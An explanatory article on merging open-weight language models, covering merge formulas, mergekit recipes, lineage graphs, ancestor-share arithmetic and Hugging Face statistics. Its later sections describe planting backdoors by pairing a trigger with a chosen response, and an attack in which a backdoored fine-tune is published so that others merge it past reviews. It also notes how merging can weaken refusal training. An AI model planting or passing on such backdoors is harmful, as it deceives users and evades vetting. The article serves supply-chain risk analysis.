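# Merged AI models with several parents, and how a flaw spreads through them

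## What merging is and how a model comes to have several parents

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks into a single new network, usually without further training. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a network learns during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A mid-sized language model has about eight billion of them. A merging program combines the weights of the parent models by a formula and writes out a new model, usually the same size as one parent. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, compare merging with an ensemble, which runs several models side by side and pools their answers. An ensemble of three models takes three times as much computation to run as one model, while a merge of three takes no more than one.

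Merging depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. People share them mostly on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for models and datasets. A company such as Meta, Mistral AI or Alibaba trains a base model on a very large body of text and publishes it. Other people train that model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical texts or program code, and publish the result as a fine-tune. A fine-tune has one parent, even if that parent is itself a fine-tune, so a family that grows only by fine-tuning forms a tree. A merge has at least two parents, each with its own training data and author.

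Merging is older than large language models. Song and Zheng trace it to two findings from 2018. Garipov and colleagues showed that curves of low loss (the error that training reduces) connect independently trained networks in weight space, and Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging snapshots from a single training run gives a network that performs better on new data. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues extended the averaging to separate fine-tunes, calling the results "model soups". Soon afterwards, Ilharco and colleagues showed that one can add together the changes from fine-tunes for entirely different tasks.

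### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Linear averaging takes N parents and mixing weights α₁ to αₙ that sum to 1, and computes at every position in the list:

θ(merge) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ

When every mixing weight is 1/N, this is a plain average, which Wortsman and colleagues named the uniform soup. Their greedy soup adds candidates one at a time and keeps each one only if the new average has a lower loss on held-out data, so it can have fewer parents than candidates.

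Task arithmetic starts from the base model, with weights θ₀, and treats each fine-tune as a change to it. The change is the task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀: one number per weight, giving how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction. The merge adds a scaled sum of these changes back to the base:

θ(merge) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Three weights are enough to see the difference. Suppose a base model and two fine-tunes, A and B, have the following values.

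| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Fine-tune A | 1.4 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Task vector of A | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Task vector of B | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Linear average, half of each | 1.15 | 1.85 | −0.9 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 for both | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| TIES, keeping two changes of three | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

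The average moves the first weight by only 0.15, although A had moved it by 0.4. Task arithmetic with both λ at 1 moves it by 0.3, because it adds the two changes at full size. A and B changed the third weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel. This is called interference in the merging literature.

Substituting θᵢ − θ₀ for τᵢ in the task arithmetic formula and collecting terms gives θ(merge) = (1 − Σλᵢ)θ₀ + Σλᵢθᵢ. If the λ values sum to 1, the base drops out and task arithmetic is the same as linear averaging. In the example, both methods give 1.15, 1.85 and −0.9 when λ = 0.5 for both parents. If the λ values sum to less than 1, the base model makes up the rest of the mixture. If they sum to 2, as in the table, the base has a coefficient of −1.

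### Slerp, TIES, DARE and layer stacking

The usual names for the other methods come from mergekit, an open-source program. Charles Goddard wrote it, and Arcee AI, an American company, acquired it around the start of 2024 (Goddard and Atkins, 2025, *Meet MergeKit v0.1*). NVIDIA uses mergekit to introduce developers to merging, and PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep-learning framework, has its own merging tool with the same method names.

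Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation, combines exactly two models. It treats each block of weights as an arrow and moves from one arrow to the other along an arc instead of a straight line:

θ(merge) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Ω is the angle between the arrows, and t runs from 0 (the first model) to 1 (the second). The arc matters because it preserves length, whereas the straight average of two equally long arrows at right angles has only 71 percent of their length. Two fine-tunes of one base usually point in almost the same direction, so the arc and the straight line nearly coincide.

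TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", is task arithmetic with two extra steps to reduce interference. It first trims each task vector to its largest changes, keeping a share set by a parameter named density. Then, at each weight, it elects the sign whose changes have the larger total size and discards the changes with the opposite sign. In the table, a density of two thirds removes A's +0.1 and B's −0.1. On the third weight, B's +0.4 is larger than A's −0.2, so TIES discards A's change and keeps B's in full. A parent can therefore determine the whole change at one weight and have no effect at the next.

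DARE, short for "drop and rescale", drops weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to keep the expected value the same. If it keeps half of the changes, for example, it doubles each one. It can then add up the remaining changes (the "dare_linear" variant) or combine them using the sign election from TIES ("dare_ties"). PaddlePaddle's table of methods lists the sparsifying step and the merging step separately for each method. Because the dropping is random, two people who run the same DARE recipe with different random seeds get different weights.

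Passthrough merging copies whole layers, the successive processing stages of a network, from one or more models and stacks them into an unusually deep new model. It doesn't combine the models' numbers, so each layer comes from a single parent. Hobbyists call the result a frankenmerge. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) gives Goliath-120b as a popular example and notes that the same layer stacking is the first step in the method behind SOLAR-10.7B, a model by the Korean company Upstage. A related script in mergekit packs several whole models into a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing component selects the parts that handle each input.

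Goddard and colleagues tried four of the methods on one pair of parents, Meditron-7B (Meta's Llama 2 7B with further training on medical text) and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the linear merge scored 39.10, against 38.40 for Meditron and 35.90 for the chat model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 48.44, against 33.06 for Meditron and 46.37 for the chat model. The slerp merge came within half a point of the linear one on all six benchmarks, as expected from the small-angle argument. TIES and DARE-TIES did worse on most of them. According to the paper's text, every merge beat Meditron on the medical benchmarks, but the paper's own figures put DARE-TIES at 36.37 on the licensing questions, below Meditron. One pair of parents is not enough to rank the methods in general, but the results do illustrate why people merge models.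 A few minutes of arithmetic produced a model that beat both parents on both kinds of test.

### Why parents normally share an architecture and a base

All the formulas above combine the number at one position in one model with the number at the same position in another. This requires the models to have the same architecture, meaning the same layers with the same dimensions. For the result to be useful, the two positions must also play the same role, which a shared architecture does not guarantee. Reordering a layer's hidden units and adjusting the neighboring connections to match does not change the function the network computes, so a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᴸ equivalent arrangements. Two networks trained from different random starting points will end up with unrelated arrangements, so averaging them mixes, for example, unit 17 of one with a unit 17 that does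 something else in the other.

A common base removes this problem, because fine-tuning starts from units that already have their roles and moves the weights only a little. Song and Zheng express the benefit of closeness as a bound. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two models and S measures how sharply the loss can curve, then

loss(average) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (S/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The left side is the damage from averaging, and the right side grows with the square of the distance between the parents. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the damage, and when the parents are far apart, that bound is too high to be useful.

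The loss barrier is a second way to express the condition. It is the highest loss on the straight line between the two models' weights, minus the loss of the worse model. If the barrier is zero, the models have "linear mode connectivity", and every weighted average of them works about as well as they do. Fine-tunes of the same base model usually meet this condition, while independently trained networks usually do not. Song and Zheng still consider it an open question why large language models meet it so well after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

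Researchers have developed methods that line up the hidden units of independently trained models before averaging them. Goddard and colleagues judged in 2024 that these methods were less widely adopted and less successful than merging models that share a starting point, and mergekit's current list of methods still consists almost entirely of techniques for related models. Some authors explicitly restrict their merges to related models. Each of the four merges in *NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges*, for example, combines only models with the same architecture and the same base. This makes lineage easier to study, because the parents of a typical merge are siblings or cousins descended from the same base model.

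### A merge recipe, line by line

Arcee AI's *mergekit* documentation explains that the user writes a short configuration file, rather than program code, and gives it to the program. The file is in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. This file, the merge recipe, lists the parents, the method, the mixing weights and the other settings needed to reproduce the merge. The file below uses invented model names and contains two recipes separated by three dashes.

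```yaml
name: half-and-half
merge_method: linear
models:
  - model: clinic/medical-8b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
  - model: devshop/code-8b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
dtype: bfloat16
---
merge_method: task_arithmetic
base_model: lab/base-8b
models:
  - model: half-and-half
    parameters:
      weight: 0.6
  - model: hobbyist/chat-8b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.4
dtype: bfloat16
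```

The first line names the product of the first merge. The "merge_method" line selects the formula, here linear averaging. The "models" section lists the parents, each by its address on the Hub (account name, slash, model name) or by a folder on the user's own disk. Each "weight" is a mixing weight, the α of the first formula. In linear merges, mergekit by default rescales the mixing weights to sum to 1, so 1 and 1 would have the same effect as 0.5 and 0.5. The "dtype" line sets the number format. The bfloat16 format stores each model weight in two bytes, so a model with eight billion weights makes a file of about 16 gigabytes.

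The second recipe uses task arithmetic, so it needs a "base_model", θ₀, which the program subtracts from each parent's weights to get task vectors. Its first parent is "half-and-half", the output of the merge above. Nothing marks half-and-half as a merge, so the program treats it like any other set of weights with the right shape. The finished model's parents are chat-8b and half-and-half, and its grandparents are medical-8b and code-8b.

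Other fields allow finer control. A "slices" section can replace "models" to take particular layers from particular parents, which is how users write passthrough merges. Users can also vary a weight by layer or by component. A "tokenizer" section handles parents with different vocabularies, which can arise when a fine-tune's author adds new tokens (a token is a word or word fragment that the model handles as one unit). If only one parent has a given token, mergekit copies that parent's numbers for it into the other parents, and a linear average then returns those numbers unchanged. So even a parent with a tiny mixing weight can supply all of the merged model's numbers for such a token.

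Real merge recipes need careful reading. *Echidna dolphin 1m stone*, a linear merge on the Hub, gives one parent a weight of 6.0 and the other 0.06. If the default rescaling applied, the result is 99 percent the first model and 1 percent the second. Judging by their names, one parent is a 7B model and the other belongs to the Llama 3 8B family, so the pairing goes against the rule that parents should share a common base. *dolphin hermes stone l3 8b 1m* uses task arithmetic, with Dolphin 2.9, itself a fine-tune, as the base. It adds only Hermes 2 Pro, at a weight of 0.5 with rescaling switched on. Rescaling turns a lone weight of 0.5 into 1, so the merge adds the whole difference between Hermes and Dolphin to Dolphin, which gives Hermes. If the program worked as documented, this merge is, apart from rounding, a copy of one of its two declared parents.

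The "base_model" field can mislead readers for the same reason. In a TIES or DARE recipe it normally holds the pretrained model that the whole family shares, but in a slerp recipe it is whichever of the two parents is at t = 0.

### Why people chain merges

Most merged models can be merged again immediately, because they have the same architecture and base as their parents, and an average of models with similar weights has weights similar to theirs. Arcee AI's *mergekit-multi* command runs a series of merges. It reads a file such as the one above, works out which merges depend on which, and runs them in order. The example in its documentation has three stages. The first averages Mistral 7B with BioMistral, a medical fine-tune, the second combines the result with Hermes 2 Pro by slerp, and the third merges that result with OpenHermes 2.5 using DARE-TIES. By default the program stores the intermediate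 merges and reuses them, so the last stage can be changed and rerun quickly.

The other reason is that merging takes much less computation than training. It needs no training data, and the program does arithmetic on the weights in a single pass. The program loads only the weights it needs for each step, so a merge can run on an ordinary processor or with as little as 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Goddard and colleagues mention running merges on laptops without a graphics card. They also built a web page where users can upload a recipe and receive the merged model in their Hub account, without installing anything or needing their own hardware to run the merge.

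Merging takes so little compute that people can leave the choice of parents to chance. kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* describes a Hub program by Maxime Labonne that picked two models at random from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models by benchmark score. It merged them with fixed settings, using slerp with probability 0.4 and DARE-TIES with probability 0.6. Merges had reached top places on that leaderboard, as Song and Zheng note, so the program could easily pick merges as parents. Other projects find merge recipes by evolutionary search, testing many combinations and varying the best. Goddard and colleagues counted thousands of models merged with mergekit by 2024.

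### What mergekit is now and what it leaves beside the weights

The documentation of Arcee AI's *mergekit* listed eight values for the method field in December 2024 and eighteen in March 2026, including Multi-SLERP, a version of slerp that accepts more than two models. Goddard and Atkins announced version 0.1 in February 2025. For part of that year, the company distributed the program under the Business Source License, which restricts some commercial uses. Atkins (2025), in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*, reports that this created legal uncertainty and slowed adoption, and that the program went back to an open-source license, the LGPL v3, on 31 October 2025. In June 2026, *mergekit* was at version 0.1.4 on the Python Package Index, the standard download site for Python software.

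Along with the merged weights, mergekit writes two files that describe how it made them. The first, README.md, serves as the model card, the page that visitors to the Hub see first. It gives the method, the base if there is one, the parents and the full recipe. The second, mergekit_config.yml, contains only the recipe. In mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, a slerp merge on the Hub, the recipe takes up 433 bytes of a 16.1-gigabyte repository. Anyone can use the recipe to repeat the merge and check it, if the parents are still online.

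However, Arcee AI invites users to edit or rewrite the generated card, and nothing requires them to upload either file. How often they do would have to be measured. If an author chains several merges but uploads only the last model and its recipe, that recipe lists an intermediate parent such as "half-and-half" that exists only on the author's disk.

### Four kinds of flaw

A flaw is a defect in a model that its users would want to know about. Discussions of merged models often mention four kinds, which enter the merging arithmetic at different points.

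A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has planted on purpose. The attacker fine-tunes a model on examples that pair a trigger, perhaps a rare phrase, with a chosen response, such as insecure code or a false statement. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The backdoor is part of the fine-tune's task vector, the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. A merge that includes the fine-tuned model takes in some portion of that change, and the method and mixing weight determine how much.

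Merging does little to dilute a weakness of the base model, because all the parents inherit it. For example, an odd string of characters that gets the base model to ignore its instructions may also work on models derived from it. If no fine-tune has changed a particular weight, every task vector is zero at that position, and linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all keep the base model's value.

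Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Some people remove it deliberately and publish "uncensored" versions, and later fine-tuning on harmless material can remove it by accident. Merging can also weaken it unintentionally. A chat model's refusals are part of its task vector, so a recipe that gives the chat model a weight of 0.4 carries over only 40% of that vector. The merged model may then refuse less than its chat parent did.

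If a fine-tuned model was trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, its score on that benchmark overstates its ability. The model may be harmless to use, but anyone who compares models by score will rank it too high. That includes people who choose parents for a merge from the top of a leaderboard, so this contamination makes a model more likely to be merged.

A model with a flawed ancestor is exposed to the flaw, but it counts as affected only once a test has found the flaw in the model itself. The arithmetic of a merge can weaken a parent's change, cancel it or pass it on whole, and whether the behavior survives has to be tested separately.

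## Lineage as a graph instead of a tree

A lineage graph has a node for each model and an edge from each parent to each model made from it. A base model has no incoming edges, a fine-tune has one, and a merge has two or more. A path is a chain of edges followed from parent to child. If a path leads from model X to model Y, X is an ancestor of Y and Y is a descendant of X.

A family of models that grows only by fine-tuning forms a tree. Exactly one path leads from the base model to each other member, and a tree of n models has n − 1 edges. A merge adds edges beyond that number, so a family with merges is a more general structure, a directed acyclic graph. "Acyclic" means that no path returns to its starting point, which is true of lineage graphs because a model has to exist before anyone can use it as a parent. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues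 (2025) propose a map of public models called the Model Atlas. They examined more than 400,000 documented parent-child relationships on Hugging Face and found that upload dates matched the order of descent in 99.73 percent of cases.

Cycles can still appear by accident if the graph's nodes are Hub addresses. An author may replace the files at an address with a newer version made by merging in a descendant of the old one. The address then becomes its own ancestor, even though no set of weights is its own ancestor. The Model Atlas definition avoids this because each node is a model at one specific point in its training.

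Two different paths from one ancestor to one model form a diamond. An ordinary merge usually creates one, because its parents descend from the same base. For example, *Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms*, cited from here on as *Model Merging* (2026), uses 27 Hub models descended from Mistral 7B in its evolutionary search experiments. A merge of any two of them has at least two paths back to Mistral 7B.

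A lineage graph of this kind tracks only weights. Models also influence each other through data, for instance when one writes or grades another's training examples. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) maps this wider network. It defines a model's ancestors as all the models and datasets upstream of it, counting each once. Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 409 ancestors, up to eight steps away. A graph of weights alone would not show how a flaw reached a model through text that another model wrote.

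### An example with seven models

A small family is enough to show the arithmetic. B is a base model, and three people fine-tune it into F1, F2 and F3. F1 has a flaw, for example a backdoor. Someone then makes three merges, all of them linear averages with equal mixing weights:

- M1 = ½ F1 + ½ F2
- M2 = ½ M1 + ½ F3
- M3 = ½ M1 + ½ M2

The graph has seven nodes and nine edges, three from B to the fine-tunes and two into each merge. A tree with seven nodes would have six edges. The three extra edges are there because each of the three merges has a second parent. M1 is both a parent of M3 and, through M2, its grandparent.

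M3 combines M2 with M2's own parent. Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, tested a similar kind of merge in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), which applies population genetics to families of models. In one six-generation experiment, merging a model with its own stored ancestor gave better results than merging it with a contemporary, for every random seed he used.

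### How to compute an ancestor share

An ancestor share is the fraction of a merged model's weight mixture that comes from a given ancestor. For linear averages, it follows from substituting one recipe into the next. M2 is half M1 and half F3, and M1 is half F1 and half F2, so

θ(M2) = ¼ θ(F1) + ¼ θ(F2) + ½ θ(F3)

Averaging this with M1 gives

θ(M3) = ⅜ θ(F1) + ⅜ θ(F2) + ¼ θ(F3)

F1's share is therefore 0.5 in M1, 0.25 in M2 and 0.375 in M3.

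The graph gives the same numbers if each edge into a merge is labeled with that parent's mixing weight, the weights along each path are multiplied, and the results are added over all paths. A fine-tuning edge counts as 1, because a fine-tune starts from all of its parent's weights. Two paths lead from F1 to M3. The path through M1 alone contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the path through M1 and M2 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total of 0.375.

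| Ancestor | Share in M1 | Share in M2 | Share in M3 | Paths to M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2 |
| F3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| M1 | | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| M2 | | | 0.5 | 1 |

The shares of F1, F2 and F3 add up to 1 in every merge. The shares of all ancestors add up to more than 1 because the table counts the same material again at each generation. For example, M2 is half of M3 and M1 is half of M2, so M1's share of M3 is also counted within M2's share. The base model's share is 1 in every merge, consistent with the earlier point that merging does little to dilute a weakness of the base.

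Listing paths becomes impractical in a long chain of merges. If the author continues the example by averaging the previous two merges each time, the number of paths from F1 to each merge follows the Fibonacci sequence and reaches 6,765 at M20. It is easier to go through the models from oldest to newest and give each merge the weighted average of its parents' shares. For M3 this is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25, again 0.375, and reaching M20 takes only eighteen such steps after M2.

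F1's share in this longer chain goes from 0.375 in M3 to 0.3125 in M4 and 0.344 in M5, and settles at one third. A linear merge's share is an average of its parents' shares, so it falls only when the new partner has less of the ancestor than the existing model does. M3's share is higher than M2's because M3's other parent, M1, is itself half F1. If every partner were free of F1, F1's share would halve with each merge, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. In the nineteenth century, Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare variant until it disappeared. Gilestro applies this idea of blending inheritance to models trained on the average of their parents' outputs, in the case where every partner is unrelated. The shares in averaged weights follow the same arithmetic.

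### Where the rule is only approximate

The rule is exact, apart from rounding, when every merge in the chain is a linear average. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking lineage from samples of a model's weights, all mainstream merge methods are linear or nearly linear within each tensor (a separate block of weights). As part of its evidence, the paper reports that the tool estimated the mixing weights of a DARE-TIES merge to within 0.011 of the values in its published recipe. For that merge, at least, a share computed from the recipe would be close to the true share on average.

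With slerp, the two coefficients add up to slightly more than 1. For an even merge of two models whose weights are 10 degrees apart, each coefficient is 0.502 instead of 0.5, a difference too small to matter. But slerp recipes often vary the mixing weight from layer to layer, so an ancestor has a separate share in each layer, and a single number for the whole model doesn't capture the variation. Passthrough merges are the extreme case, since each layer comes entirely from one parent.

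Task arithmetic can produce shares outside the range 0 to 1. If M1 were B plus the full task vectors of F1 and F2, with λ = 1 for both, F1 and F2 would each have a coefficient of 1 and the base a coefficient of −1. F1's task vector is then easier to trace than its weights. Multiplying along paths still works, and it gives the task vector a coefficient of 1 in M1, 0.5 in M2 and 0.75 in M3, twice the earlier figures.

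DARE preserves the average but not the individual values. Suppose the author makes M1 and M2 with "dare_linear", which here keeps half of all weight changes. M2 then has F1's change at full size in about a quarter of its weights and none of it in the rest. The rule's answer of 0.25 is correct as an average over all the weights, but no single weight has a quarter of F1's change.

TIES keeps the largest weight changes instead of a random selection. A fine-tune whose training changed the weights a lot therefore prevails at more positions than its mixing weight suggests, so a small share in the recipe can understate that parent's influence.

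The shares also don't account for how much further fine-tuning changes a model. If someone trains M2 on new data and publishes the result as F4, the fine-tuning edge counts as 1, so F1's share stays at 0.25 whether the training ran for an hour or a month. Long training may overwrite much of what F1 contributed, so after fine-tuning the share reflects only where the starting weights came from.

### How many merges there are on Hugging Face

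Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the metadata of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face up to 3 February 2026. They used the declared relationships between models to build a directed acyclic graph of 685,139 models and 682,785 edges, in which 14,455 models (2.1 percent) are merges. They also counted 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters (small trained add-ons to a parent whose own weights stay fixed), 124,908 quantized copies (which store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory) and 61,386 base models. These counts add up to about 29,000 more than the number of models in the graph, so the categories may overlap or include models that the researchers later removed.

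The count of merges could be too low, because it leaves out merges whose creators did not declare the parents, or too high, because it includes models that were not made by combining weights with a formula. Wei and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, which their graph records as a merge of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and SigLIP 2, a model that processes images. These parents have different architectures, so Eagle2.5-8B joins them as separate components, and an ancestor share would have no clear meaning. Gilestro, writing in September 2026, puts the Hub at over three million models, so the number of merges has probably grown since Wei and colleagues counted.

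Horwitz and colleagues report that merging is about 35 times more common in language models than in computer vision. They measure a model's influence by adding the downloads of all its descendants to its own, and find that merged language models have on average 30 percent more influence than non-merged models with the same parents. They don't claim that merging causes the difference. People often choose high-scoring models as parents, which could attract users to the result anyway. Whatever the cause, a flaw in a merge would on average reach more downloads than the same flaw in one of its non-merged siblings.

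Language models also have longer lines of descent than vision models. In an analysis of more than 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96 percent of vision models are one step from a foundation model, compared with 55 percent of language models. More than 5 percent of language models are at least five steps away. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found some nearly 40 generations deep.

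### Whether merges join the families together

Merging models from two separate families joins the families into one connected component, a set of models that are all linked if edge direction is ignored. Laufer and colleagues suggest that as merges become more popular, the Hugging Face graph could go through a "phase transition" after which nearly all models belong to a single huge component. By February 2026 this had happened only in part. The largest component in the graph by Wei and colleagues holds 299,490 models, 43.7 percent of the total, and there are 29,361 smaller components.

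The largest component has 299,490 models and 324,020 edges, whereas a tree of that size would have 299,489 edges. If we again ignore direction, each of the 24,531 extra edges closes a loop. The same calculation for the whole graph gives 27,008 loops, so about nine tenths of them are in the largest component. Some loops are not diamonds. For example, two merges of the same pair of unrelated models form a loop, although neither merge has two paths from the same ancestor.

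A component's size is a poor guide to how far a flaw can spread, because a flaw in the weights passes only from parent to child. F3 is in the same component as F1, but no path leads from F1 to F3, so a flaw in F1 cannot reach F3. The largest component also includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, whose architectures are too different for their weights to be averaged. The links between them must come from models like Eagle2.5-8B, other relationships that are not weight merges, or mistakes in the metadata.

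### Turning the graph into a tree

Laufer and colleagues removed the extra parents because their questions were easier to answer with a tree. In their main comparison, they used only the 191,072 fine-tuning edges to test whether related models, such as parents and children, siblings, or grandparents and grandchildren, have similar metadata. Siblings were more alike than parent-child pairs, which suggests that fine-tuning changes models in consistent directions.

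These comparisons require each pair of models to have one clear relationship. With merges in the data, M1 and M3 would count both as parent and child and as grandparent and grandchild. Laufer and colleagues note that merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivative, and leave their analysis to future work. Omitting merges has little effect on their study, but it would be a serious problem for tracing a flaw. Without merges, the example contains only B and its three fine-tunes, and F1 has no descendants.

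They also left out quantized copies and adapters, reasoning that these rarely have children. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41 percent of quantized models have none. Leaving out a quantized copy therefore rarely cuts a longer path, whereas leaving out a merge can cut off everything below it. The quantized copy is still exposed to the flaw, though, and may be the version people run.

To measure depth, Laufer and colleagues kept the merges but counted only the first-listed parent of each. They needed a tree because they were also computing structural virality, a measure from research on how content spreads online that is defined for trees. Every path in the reduced tree is also in the full graph, so the graph's longest chain of declared relationships is at least as long as the nearly 40 generations they report. However, the reduced tree can miss descendants. If M1's author lists F2 before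 F1, the tree has no edge from F1 to M1, and all three merges disappear from F1's descendants. The author chooses the order, which may have nothing to do with the mixing weights.

Merges also make it harder to count chains, the sequences of steps by which people derive one model from another. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) counted these chains using 317,133 language models in a snapshot from January 2025. When they filled in missing metadata on reuse methods, such as fine-tuning or merging, the number of traceable chains rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had appeared to stand alone turned out to belong to longer chains.

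In the example, five chains lead from B to M3, so a study that counted every chain would count M3 five times. Keeping only one parent for each merge, such as the most downloaded, would avoid the repeats, but it would drop a flawed fine-tune with few downloads. It could also hide license conflicts, which Ajibode and colleagues looked for in their chains. A merge of a popular model with a permissive license and an obscure one that forbids commercial use would appear to have no conflict.

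### Studies that keep every parent

Wei and colleagues needed all the parents to measure whether a new model replaces the ones it came from. For each model, they counted the later models from the next 90 days that build only on it (X), only on its parents (Z), or on both (Y). Their index is (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z), with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. It runs from −1, when developers continue with the parents, to 1, when they switch to the new model. For a merge, a later model counts as building on the parents if it derives from any of them. If only one parent were recorded, the count would miss developers who kept working with the others. The average over 29,286 models was −0.53, so most new models did not displace their parents.

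A search of this graph would find M1, M2 and M3 below F1. The edges run from child to parent, so the search has to follow them backward, which is easy. A more serious limit is that Wei and colleagues removed edges when they could identify the parent but not the kind of derivation. This makes sense for an index that compares fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, but a search for descendants would need those edges, because a flaw can pass through a derivation that nobody has classified.

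Deleted models break paths in a similar way. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that served as sources for others were no longer on the Hub. One was the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which 3,038 declared relationships still pointed to. The team put it back into the graph as a node and restored its connections. If M1's author deleted the model and a graph dropped its node, F1 would lose M2 and M3 as descendants, even though their recipes still name M1.

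Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, linked each merge to all its parents but ignored the direction of the edges. This suited their goal of predicting benchmark scores for 2,934 models, because the scores of a parent and its child are evidence about each other. Including lineage raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Tracing a flaw, however, requires direction. Without it, a search from F1 would reach M1, go back up to F2, which has nothing of F1 in it, and continue to B and F3, until the whole family seemed exposed.

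None of these graphs routinely records mixing weights. The Model Atlas can label its edges with details of how the child was made from the parent, but most of those details are unknown. In the graph by Wei and colleagues, every parent of a merge gets the same kind of edge, so a parent that supplies 1 percent of the mixture looks the same as one that supplies 99 percent. Such a graph can show that M3 descends from F1, but calculating F1's share of 0.375 also requires the recipes of M1, M2 and M3.

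## Why several parents widen exposure to a flaw

Suppose a test finds a backdoor in F1, one of the three fine-tunes in the example family. Anyone who uses M3, the last merge in that family, then needs three facts, each from different evidence. The lineage graph shows that M3 is exposed, because a path leads from F1 to M3. F1's ancestor share in M3 is 0.375, which is calculated from the recipes. Only a test of M3 can show whether it is affected, meaning that the backdoor also works in M3.

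Exposure and share don't determine the test result. Further training could remove a backdoor without changing the ancestor's share, and a parent with a tiny mixing weight could pass on a backdoor intact if the backdoor is in the numbers for a token that no other parent has.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that Insights DB, a security database run by the company Protect AI, had flagged as vulnerable, and found 419 models that declare one of these as their base. All 419 are exposed, but the database had flagged only 43 of them, about 10 percent. That is still roughly eight times the rate in the database as a whole, which covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. Both counts are probably too low. The 43 excludes models that had not been scanned, including most of the 24 children of one flagged sentiment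 classifier. The 419 excludes models that don't declare their base, and *modelDNA* cites an estimate that over 60 percent of Hub models have no documented parentage.

The 10 percent is not the rate at which flaws survive merging. The flaws in this database include malicious code in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model, and averaging two models' weights doesn't copy that code.

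### The argument in five premises

The case that merging widens exposure to flaws rests on five premises:

1. A merge's ancestors are its parents and all of its parents' ancestors.
2. A flaw in one fine-tune can therefore reach models that would otherwise descend only from its siblings.
3. People merge merges, so the sets of ancestors grow.
4. People choose parents by benchmark score, which favors any flaw that raises scores.
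5. Some flaws survive merging.

The first premise follows from the definition of an ancestor, which *AI Supply Chains* (2025) states in the same way for models and datasets. In the example family, M2 has the parents M1 and F3. M1's ancestors are B, F1 and F2, and F3's ancestor is B, so M2 has five ancestors in total. Every model derived from M2 also has all five as ancestors, including F1, however small F1's share becomes.

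The argument is about flaws that enter through fine-tuning, since the whole family is already exposed to any flaw in the base model.

In a family without merges, such a flaw reaches only the fine-tune's descendants, and most derivatives have none. Laufer and colleagues describe the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, a tree of 147 models. The base model has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own. A flaw in any of the other sixteen would reach no other model in the tree. One merge of a flawed child with a popular sibling would change that. In the example, M2 passes on what F3 learned, so people who liked F3 may move to M2 or its descendants and become exposed to F1 without having chosen it.

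The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) that attackers can exploit merging to bypass reviews. An attacker could, for example, publish a backdoored fine-tune that does well at a narrow task and wait for others to merge it. A company that vets the merge's author but not the models it was built from would miss the source of the backdoor.

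Merges of merges are common. Maxime Labonne, whose program merged random pairs of high-scoring models, reported in *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard* that its merge YamshadowExperiment28-7B had led the leaderboard's 7B models for a week. One of that model's two parents, YamShadow-7B, also came from the program. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) describes long chains in which people repeatedly fine-tune, merge or compress a model such as Llama 3, which makes the intermediate steps hard to trace. A user may know a merge's two parents but nothing about the models those parents were made from.

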